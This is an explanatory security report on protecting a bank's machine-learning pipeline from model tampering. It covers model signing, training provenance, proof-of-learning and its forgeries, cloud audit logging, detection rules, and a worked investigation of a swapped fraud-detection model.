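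AI companies' published commitments have mostly followed RAND's emphasis on theft. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels when it recommends protecting weights against copying. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its most capable model at the time, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Only two-person approval could help against tampering, and only if it also covered write access. Companies revise these voluntary commitments often, so the 2025 measures may differ from current policy.

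| Source | Covers tampering | Covers theft | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Yes, for data | Not a headline risk | Advice, published May 2025 |
| NIST overlay for predictive AI | Yes, through SP 800-53 | Yes, through SP 800-53 | Discussion draft, January 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes | European standard |
| RAND's security levels | Only indirectly | Yes, for weights | Research report, 2024 |
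| Anthropic's May 2025 measures | Partly | Yes, for weights | Voluntary commitment |

The bank can use the existing controls in SP 800-53 without waiting for the overlays. They cover least privilege, separation of duties and approval by two people, and an auditor can test the bank's pipeline against them. The bank would have to decide which files and accounts the controls apply to, and it should include the model bucket, the build program and the help desk's power to reset an approver's login.

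## Systems that sign models and record their training

Access controls limit who can change a model file, but an attacker with a stolen account can still replace it, and the file's permissions won't show the change. If the file is signed, the deployment program can check whether it has changed since it was signed.

### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprints that would expose a swapped model are cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of fixed length computed from files of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 characters for a one-page note or a 100-gigabyte model. Changing a single weight in the model changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

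A hash stored beside the model offers little protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. A digital signature fixes this with a pair of keys, like the pair behind a passkey. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature for the hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. At the bank, the process would work like this:

1. When the training job ends, a signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
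2. The program signs the manifest with its private key and stores the signature beside the model.
3. Before loading the model, the live service hashes the files it has fetched and compares the results with the manifest.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key and confirms that it comes from the signer the bank expects.

The identity check in the last step is essential because an attacker can sign a bad model with their own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid.

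Suppose the training job signs a model at 1 a.m. and an intruder overwrites the file at 2 a.m. The live service rejects the file because the hashes no longer match. Now suppose the intruder instead uses a data scientist's account to change the training code at 11 p.m., before the job runs. The job trains an altered model and signs it at 1 a.m., and the live service accepts the model because it passes every check.

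### The OpenSSF specification

A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker could alter the configuration without touching the weights. The Model Signing specification (OMS) from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source software security, therefore covers all the files with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that can include weights, configuration files and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't require repackaging the model.

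Companies can sign models with their existing keys or use Sigstore, a signing service for software. With Sigstore, the signer logs in and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that login. This leaves no long-lived private key to steal, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the login.

Staff at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of the signing software on 4 April 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, including Granite 4.0, released in October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). But IBM still labels signing "an experimental feature" and warns that updates may break it. Google has also tried signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, where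 a prototype signed each model automatically during upload.

These adopters publish models, and their signatures protect only the downloaders who check them. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, after training, optimising and packaging them, so a model altered during any of those stages would still receive a genuine NVIDIA signature. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's Mihai Maruseac recommends signing a model when training it and verifying it at every use.

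### Checking a model as it loads

Verifying a model at every use takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that hashing a 1.6-billion-parameter language model took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. An engineer who often restarts a service might be tempted to skip the check.

Sentry, a prototype, hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU) as it loads. An ordinary hash must process a file's blocks one after another. Sentry can instead hash thousands of blocks at once, then hash the results in pairs until one remains. Training usually shuffles its examples, so for datasets Sentry uses a hash whose parts add up to the same total in any order.

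Sentry was up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. The 269-fold speedup was with SHA-3, a hash that is slow on ordinary processors. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, Sentry was at most 30 times faster in the main tests. Signing a single hash took about 9 milliseconds. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

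Gan and Ghodsi assume an attacker who can alter a model or dataset at any point before it reaches the GPU's memory, including on the user's own disk. They trust the people who sign and verify, and the key management system. They cite the ByteDance intern case as an attack that succeeded because nobody verified models and datasets. The example fits poorly, because the alleged tampering was with code, which Sentry doesn't check.

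### Recording what a training job used

To catch changes made before it signs a model, a company needs provenance, a record of which data, code, settings and identity produced the model. If the training code writes this record, an attacker who controls the code can falsify the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform write it instead.

A user of AIBoMGen uploads a dataset, a model definition and settings. The platform trains the model with its own fixed program, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that lists them and describes the software environment. These extra steps took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, regardless of training time, and added less than 0.2% to the longest job, which trained for 231 seconds.

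The main drawback is that users can't run their own training code, because that code could tamper with the record. The proof of concept also handles only classification and regression (predicting categories or numbers) in TensorFlow. The bank might accept these limits for its nightly job, but its data scientists could hardly do research under them.

Vandendriessche and colleagues consider tampering with inputs, the training process, finished files and access to the platform. They acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would pass, and that a stolen signing key would undermine the records. The platform relies on an outside login service and doesn't alert anyone to suspicious activity, so someone who stole a user's account could submit a poisoned dataset and receive a properly signed record of it. Once the bank knew that a training table was bad, it could still look up the table's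 hash in the records and find every model trained on it.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A signature check at loading doesn't protect a model from later changes in memory. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and sign a report of what they loaded, but the report covers only the program's initial state. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this protection to the moment when a model produces an answer.

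The EVOLVE system passes most of a program's memory writes through a small monitor. The monitor marks the run as invalid if any code outside the requested model writes to the answer. The processor then signs a report that ties together the input, the answer and the monitor's result.

Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The largest increase was under 2 milliseconds, which a bank would hardly notice when scoring a payment. The largest model was only 29 megabytes, so these figures are a poor guide to the delay for a large language model.

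EVOLVE assumes that the attacker may control the host computer and exploit faults in the model's software. It trusts the processor's hardware and firmware, and excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The bank could use it to prove that the approved model scored a particular payment, but the report would not reveal a backdoor in that model.

### Repeating part of the training

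Someone who doesn't trust the training platform can check its record by repeating some of the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should save its weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the data and the settings. A verifier loads the saved weights *W*ₜ, repeats the next *k* training steps and obtains *W*′ₜ₊ₖ. The verifier accepts the stretch if

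*d*(*W*′ₜ₊ₖ, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) < *δ*,

where *d* measures the distance between the repeated weights and the saved ones, and *δ* is the largest difference the verifier will tolerate.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round their results. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders. The differences accumulate over many training steps, so two untampered runs can end with different weights and therefore completely different hashes.

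Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who owned a model and to check the work of untrusted computers in shared training. They argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. That would deter someone who wanted credit for work they hadn't done, but much less so an intruder with a stolen account, who can train a backdoored model properly at the victim's expense.

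The claim about how much computation a forgery requires did not last either. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented forgeries that required less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had written the original proposal, found that those forgeries worked only under loose settings that a verifier could tighten. They then produced forgeries that worked across settings and required a fraction of the computation. These exploited two weaknesses. The verifier's tolerance for rounding error could also hide false steps, and the verifier checked only some steps, which let a forger influence which ones were checked. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training behaves.

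*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a later protocol that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and tests whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on. The protocol's developers had tested it against single attacks but not combinations of them.

### Making the repeat match exactly

Another approach removes the need for a tolerance. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same bits, even on a different kind of processor. Their software fixes the order of every sum, the way each machine rounds, the random numbers and the sequence of the data. It also hashes the training state at every step. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so the researchers propose that many people each check a few steps.

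The training ran about five times slower than it would have in ordinary PyTorch. Gensyn, the company that built the model, owns the software that makes this possible. *Hawkeye*, another 2026 project, doesn't change the original training and reproduces the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor during the check. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that *Hawkeye* can already do this exactly for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's GPUs.

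A company that controls both runs can reduce overhead by using the same type of machine for both and settings that make the results repeatable. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

One system is designed for customers who pay another firm to fine-tune a model. The firm must seal its records before it learns which steps the customer will check, so it can't prepare only those steps. But random checks easily miss a small change. If the firm altered one step out of 200, checking ten would have a 5% chance of including it. With ten altered steps, the chance of including at least one rises to 41%. The customer would need to check 180 steps to have a 90% chance of including a single altered one.

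Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating checks on steps with unusual changes in the model's error or weights. Their method flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. It cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but increased it by 38% for skipped steps. They also chose the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real customer wouldn't know.

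Zero-knowledge proofs let someone verify a calculation without repeating it or seeing the private data behind it. According to figures cited by Chantasantitam and colleagues, proving the training of a logistic regression, a very simple kind of model, takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself. At that rate, proving one minute of training would take between about nine hours and three days.

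All of these methods test whether the training matched its record. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the firm declared in advance, because repeating the training with the same poisoned data will produce a perfect match. Donaghy and colleagues' system would expose undisclosed data, but someone still has to examine the disclosed data for poison.

### When the attacker can sign

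The most serious objection to signing is that an attacker may take over an account that can sign. If the bank lets its data scientists sign models, an attacker with one of their accounts can upload a backdoored model with a valid signature. The Kaggle prototype has this weakness because it signs under the uploader's account. The prototype would help against a fake company page, since the site controls who may sign for an organisation, but an attacker with a real employee's session would sign as that employee.

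Attackers have already released malicious versions of ordinary software with valid signatures. On 11 May 2026, they published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of web-development tools. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral. The signed TanStack files also had provenance that correctly named the repository and the build process. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains that the attackers had got their own code into the release process and used its token to sign the files.

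SLSA's third level requires an isolated build service to keep builds from affecting one another and to hold the signing key where no build can reach it. SLSA concludes that a service meeting this standard would have prevented the TanStack attack. At the bank, such a service would sign only models it had trained itself from reviewed code, and no data scientist could sign anything. The bank would still have to trust the service, its administrators and the reviewers. SLSA acknowledges that isolation moves trust to whoever controls the build process rather than removing the need for it.

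Sigstore records each signature in a public log, so a company can watch for signatures that someone else made under its identity. This works only if someone is watching, and it doesn't stop the first bad model from reaching users. Both TanStack runs that published malicious files had ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught them within minutes. The bank expects one signature a night, so a second would stand out. But if an attacker changed the code of the nightly job, the log would show only the expected signature.

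The bank could also require a second approver's signature. Like any two-person approval, this works only if the approver is careful and the two accounts are hard to steal together.

SLSA also suggests an independent rebuild, in which a separate party builds the same software from the same source and compares the results. The bank's model trains in one night, so the bank could train it twice, in two environments with different administrators, and release it only if the hashes of the two models matched. The bank would need the same type of machine in both environments and would have to trust the code and data that both runs shared.

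| What the attacker does at the bank | Data scientists can sign | Only an isolated service can sign | Isolated service and a second training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a signed file without permission to sign | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Signs a bad model with a data scientist's account | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Takes over the production training environment | Missed | Missed | Caught |
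| Gets harmful training code past a reviewer | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Submits false fraud reports as a customer | Missed | Missed | Missed |

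## Audit logs and what investigators can recover from them

A signature check can keep a replaced model out of service, but it doesn't reveal who replaced the file or what else that person changed. To find out, the bank's investigators need an audit trail, a record of who did what, to which object and when. Cloud platforms record some of this automatically, but the customer usually has to turn on the logging that would show someone overwriting a model file.

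### Administrative records and file records

An administrative record shows an action on the cloud set-up, such as starting a training job, changing a role or deploying a model. A file record shows someone reading or writing stored data, such as a training table or a model file. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep administrative records by default at no charge, but customers generally have to switch on file records and pay for them.

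| Provider | Record | On by default | Kept for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Administrative | Yes | 90 days | Free |
| Amazon | File | No | As long as the customer stores it | $0.10 per 100,000 entries, plus storage |
| Google | Administrative | Yes, always | 400 days | Free |
| Google | File | Only for BigQuery | 30 days, unless the customer changes it | $0.50 per gibibyte (1.07 gigabytes) after the first 50 each month |
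| Microsoft | Administrative | Yes | 90 days | Free |
| Microsoft | File | No | About a month in Microsoft's log service, unless the customer extends it | About $0.05 to $2.30 per gigabyte |

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, nobody can alter the free 90-day record kept by CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, but it doesn't include file reads or writes. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* tells customers to check whether they have turned on logging for these. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* and Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* describe similar defaults. Microsoft's prices vary by plan and region. The range in the table is for the eastern United States and comes from groundcover, a monitoring company, which took it from Microsoft's price feed.

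Providers leave file records off mainly because there can be so many of them. AWS charges for each read or write it records, regardless of file size. If the bank's nightly run makes 10,000 reads and writes, a month of records costs about 30 cents. A company that trains every night on 10 million separate images would produce 300 million entries a month and pay about $300. It could record only writes to the model bucket for almost nothing, but then it would have no record of anyone stealing a model.

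Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends file records where possible but says that customers can probably leave them out of development projects. The bank could reasonably do this to save on logging, because Google writes each entry to the project that owns the data. If a data scientist read the production table from the experiments project, the bank would still have a record of it.

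Some intrusions last longer than the retention periods. The group that collected source code went unnoticed for at least 18 months, which is longer than even Google's 400 days. Keeping records for longer is cheap. If the bank produced 10 gibibytes of file records a month on Google Cloud and kept them for two years, the extra storage would eventually cost about $2.30 a month.

### A replaced file that nobody recorded

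Overwriting a model file involves no administrative action, so administrative logs don't record it. In IBM's S3 scenario, an AWS customer with default settings would have had a record of the attacker using the stolen key to look through the registry, but not of the attacker using it to replace the file.

The bucket would still show when the file last changed, and a fingerprint of the approved version would show that the contents were different, but neither would identify the account responsible. Switching on file logging after the discovery doesn't help, because the provider can't reconstruct entries it never wrote. Azed, Dreymann and P (2025), in *Cloud forensics*, give the same warning about Azure's storage logs, which investigators often find were never fully switched on.

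Google Cloud's default audit logging can cover only part of a pipeline. If the bank kept its training table in BigQuery and its models in Cloud Storage, the logs would show someone altering the table but not someone replacing the model trained on it.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

The clearest evidence that detection can depend on which logs a customer has comes from an intrusion into email accounts. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a Chinese espionage operation that got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The report is by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry specialists. The intruders had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens, so they didn't need to deceive any of the mailboxes' owners.

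The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its security staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log of each time someone accessed items in a mailbox. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium licence, which the department had, so a customer with a cheaper licence could not have written the same alert. The department reported the intrusion to Microsoft, which then identified other victims.

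The log alone was not enough to confirm an intrusion, because the alert had produced false alarms before and the activity could have passed for normal use. The staff investigated anyway, but by then the intruders had taken about 60,000 emails from the department.

The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum level of logging at no extra charge. Microsoft has since given more customers the mailbox log and doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft's own investigators also lacked logs of the key's theft because of the company's retention rules, and when the Board reported, they still did not know how the intruders had obtained it.

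This is one intrusion into a different kind of service, so it can't show how often file records would expose a tampered model. But if the bank relied on default records, it would be in much the same position as the customers with cheaper licences. An intruder with a valid credential could read and write files, and the bank would have no log entries on which to base an alert.

### IBM's detection rules

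Hawkins published detection rules along with IBM's attack scenarios. The rule for a replaced model on SageMaker looks for a single identity at a single IP address that does five things within 24 hours:

- lists the models
- looks up the details of one
- checks whether the bucket keeps old versions of files
- downloads a file
- uploads a file

None of these actions is suspicious by itself. The combination is more informative because an intruder who has just taken over an account doesn't know where the models are and has to look them up. The bank's nightly job has the location in its settings and would rarely search for it.

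A similar rule for stolen models leaves out the upload. Both rules depend on file records, which AWS does not keep by default, so neither can raise an alert on an account with those settings. The rule for malicious start-up scripts looks for an identity that lists the notebooks, creates a start-up script, and then stops, changes and restarts a notebook. AWS records all such administrative actions on SageMaker by default, so this rule has a better chance of raising an alert.

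The Azure rule combines storage logs with records of people viewing models and data stores. Hawkins says it matches them by subscription and resource group, which are containers for a customer's resources. In a busy workspace, a rule that matched only on these fields could link one person's viewing of a model or data store to another person's write to storage.

Data scientists will also trigger these rules in ordinary work. Someone who wants to improve the fraud-detection model looks through the registry, downloads the current version, trains a variant and saves it, often in a single day. Suppose each of the bank's twelve data scientists does this twice a week. The rules would produce 24 false alarms a week, or about 1,250 a year. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take eight hours a week. If a real attack came once in five years, about one alarm in 6,000 would be genuine, and staff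 would probably have stopped reading the alarms carefully long before then.

Hawkins shows each rule identifying the account that IBM used in its own simulated attack, which confirms that the rules work on the sequence he wrote them for. The demonstration doesn't test them against another team's attack or a month of a real company's logs, and he reports no false-alarm rate, so the rules are best treated as a starting point.

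The bank could write a narrower rule because it knows how its own pipeline should behave. Nobody has a good reason to change the file of an approved model, so an alert on any write to such a file would produce almost no false alarms. It would also work whether or not the intruder had looked through the registry first. People overwrite files in the experiments bucket all the time, but IBM's broader rule may still be useful there as a search after an account takeover, when investigators already have a suspect account.

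### The person behind a service account

After investigators find a suspicious write, they need to know who was responsible, but the log entry often contains only the name of a service account. AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* explains the problem for one of SageMaker's workspaces. The role identifies the user if each user has a separate one, but when several users share a role, their entries look the same.

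AWS can add the user's profile name to log entries, including those for a training job's later actions. But the setting is off by default, according to AWS's *Turn on sourceIdentity in CloudTrail logs for SageMaker AI Studio Classic*, and it doesn't work in shared workspaces. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* describes trusted identity propagation, which also records the individual user. AWS's *Audit trail management*, an older guide, suggests giving each user a separate role. Without any of these, investigators have to compare when files were written with when jobs were running, and they can only guess if several jobs ran at once under the same role.

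When someone uses an Azure storage account's shared key, or a signed link made with that key, the log does not identify that person. Microsoft suggests looking instead at the IP address and the program that made the request. A customer who keeps Azure Machine Learning's default shared key could have complete file records and still not learn whose account replaced a model. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* recommends turning off shared keys and signed links and using ordinary logins.

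Azure records a hash of a signed link's signature with each request, and Azed and colleagues use it to connect all the requests made with the same link, even from different IP addresses. Azure doesn't record the creation of links made with a shared key. The newer kind of link uses a key requested through a user's login, and Azure records that request along with the user's name.

IP addresses are less helpful on Google Cloud. When a service agent makes a request, Google Cloud replaces the address with the word "private", even if an employee's action caused the request.

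### An example: two nights at the bank

Suppose the bank has switched on file records but has not yet adopted the stricter access controls. Each entry includes the number of the job that made it. On Tuesday at 9 a.m., an investigator receives an alert about a write to an approved model and combines the cloud records with those from the login system and the code repository.

| Entry | Time | Identity | Action | Type of record |
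|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 01:40 | Training account, nightly job | Wrote the file of model 211 | File |
| 2 | Monday 04:10 | Deployment account | Approved model 211 and put it live | Administrative |
| 3 | Monday 19:52 | Data scientist 7 | Logged in from an unfamiliar device | Login |
| 4 | Monday 20:03 | Data scientist 7 | Started job 5518 as the training account | Administrative |
| 5 | Monday 20:26 | Training account, job 5518 | Wrote the file of model 211 | File |
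| 6 | Monday 20:41 | Data scientist 7 | Changed the training code | Repository |
| 7 | Monday 23:15 | Deployment account | Loaded model 211 after a restart | File |
| 8 | Tuesday 01:40 | Training account, nightly job | Wrote the file of model 212 | File |
| 9 | Tuesday 04:10 | Deployment account | Approved model 212 and put it live | Administrative |

Entry 5 is the suspicious change. The training account writes model files every night, so its name in the log is not unusual, but the bank had approved model 211 sixteen hours earlier and nothing should have written to its file again. Investigators can trace the job number to entry 4, where data scientist 7 started job 5518. Entry 3 suggests that someone else may have been using data scientist 7's account.

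The investigator should call the employee on a number already on file before drawing any conclusion. An audit log identifies only the account, and an intruder using a stolen session produces the same entries as the account's owner. If the employee was at home on Monday evening and started no job, this is an account takeover. If the employee did start it, the bank may be dealing with a mistake or an insider.

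Default records would omit entries 1, 5, 7 and 8. The investigator would see a data scientist who logged in one evening, started a job and edited some code. Only the hour and the device would be unusual for a data scientist.

### Finding the last trustworthy model

Restoring the first version of model 211, from before the overwrite, is safe only if the intruder had no access earlier. The investigator therefore searches further back and finds that on Friday afternoon someone added an authenticator app to the account that the employee doesn't recognise.

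The intruder may have had access since Friday afternoon, so the last model that certainly predates the known intrusion is model 208, which the nightly job made early on Friday.

| Model | What the records show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 208, Friday | Made before the first sign of the intruder | Restore it now |
| 209 and 210, weekend | Made after the first sign; no unexplained changes found | Keep out of service until checked |
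| 211, first version | Made after the first sign; no unexplained changes found | Keep out of service until checked |
| 211, second version | Written by job 5518 | Keep a copy as evidence and never load it |
| 212, Tuesday | Trained with code changed from the stolen account | Withdraw and retrain |

The bank can restore model 208 only if it kept a protected copy, or a fingerprint or signed training record to compare with the file in the bucket. The model is four days old, so it is probably slightly less accurate, but the bank needs it for only a day or so. If the bank's login records had gone back only to Saturday, the investigator would have missed the new authenticator and might have restored model 210 with more confidence than the evidence justified.

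The bank should end all of data scientist 7's sessions, change the password and remove the added authenticator. It should also stop job 5518 if it is still running and cancel the temporary credentials the job received. If the platform can cancel these credentials only for the whole training account, legitimate jobs will also fail and need restarting. The bank should also replace any other secret the job could read. On Azure, this might include a storage account key, which never expires. Replacing the key also cancels every signed link made from it, and Azed and colleagues warn that this can break programs that depend on the key.

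The investigator also has to check whether the intruder gave access to any other accounts. In a scenario from Azed and colleagues, an intruder takes over an account that owns a group of resources and uses it to give storage roles to a second account. Locking only the first account would leave the intruder with access. The bank's data scientists can't assign roles, but its platform engineers can, so the investigator would have to search much more widely if an engineer's account were taken over.

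Retraining starts from the code as it was before Friday afternoon, plus any later changes that a second person has now reviewed. The bank should compare the recent training tables with its dated copies and look for writes by anything except the data-preparation job. Then it can train a new model and test it against model 208.

The altered models also scored payments for almost ten hours, from 23:15 on Monday until the alert. AWS can record requests to a live model but not their contents, so the logs wouldn't show which payments the model approved. The bank can find those payments in its own records and score them again with model 208. It should do this before the next training run, because customers will not yet have reported most of the fraud and the data-preparation job would otherwise add fraudulent payments to the training table as honest ones.

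### Protecting the logs

An intruder who can delete the log can remove entry 5, leaving the investigator with the same gaps that the default settings leave. Providers protect administrative records against this. Customers can't change or delete entries in Microsoft's activity log, and Google Cloud doesn't let them delete the store that holds its administrative records or change what goes into it. File records, which would show a replaced model, have no such protection unless the customer arranges it.

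The most useful step is to send file records to a separate cloud account. AWS suggests this mainly because it makes records from many buckets easier to search, but it also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen account. If the bank's platform engineers also ran the log account, an attacker with one stolen login could alter a model and erase the evidence. Security staff who have no role in the pipeline should run the log account, and the pipeline's accounts should have no permissions in it.

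Write-once storage protects the log from the log account's own administrators. A retention lock of the kind the bank uses for released models suits logs even better than models, because nobody needs to correct an old log entry. The lock should last longer than an intruder might plausibly stay hidden. If someone shortens the retention period of an unlocked log on Google Cloud, Google Cloud keeps the expired entries for another seven days, and a customer who notices within that time can recover them by lengthening the period again.

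Chained hashes make alterations visible wherever the log is stored. The logging program computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces before hashing them. If someone edits entry 5 in the bank's log, *h*₅ and every later hash no longer match. Removing entry 5 has the same effect, because entry 6 then follows the wrong hash.

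Someone who controls the whole store could edit the entry and recompute every later hash. To make this detectable, the bank should regularly copy the latest hash and the number of entries to a place that the log's administrators can't change. If it had copied *h*₇ at 23:30 on Monday, a recomputed chain would give a different value for *h*₇, and the investigator would know that someone had changed one of the first seven entries. The investigator could use the count to detect whether someone had cut entries off the end. CloudTrail can do something similar by issuing a signed list of log-file hashes every hour, with each list linked to the one before.

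A hash chain can't reveal an action that the platform never recorded. If an intruder with an administrator's account switched off file records at 20:00, the chain would be intact and entry 5 would not exist. But switching them off is an administrative action, so on AWS it appears in the free 90-day record, which the customer's own logging settings don't affect. The bank should treat any such entry in that record as an emergency, because engineers rarely have a legitimate reason to stop recording writes to the model bucket, and when they do, they can announce the interruption in advance.
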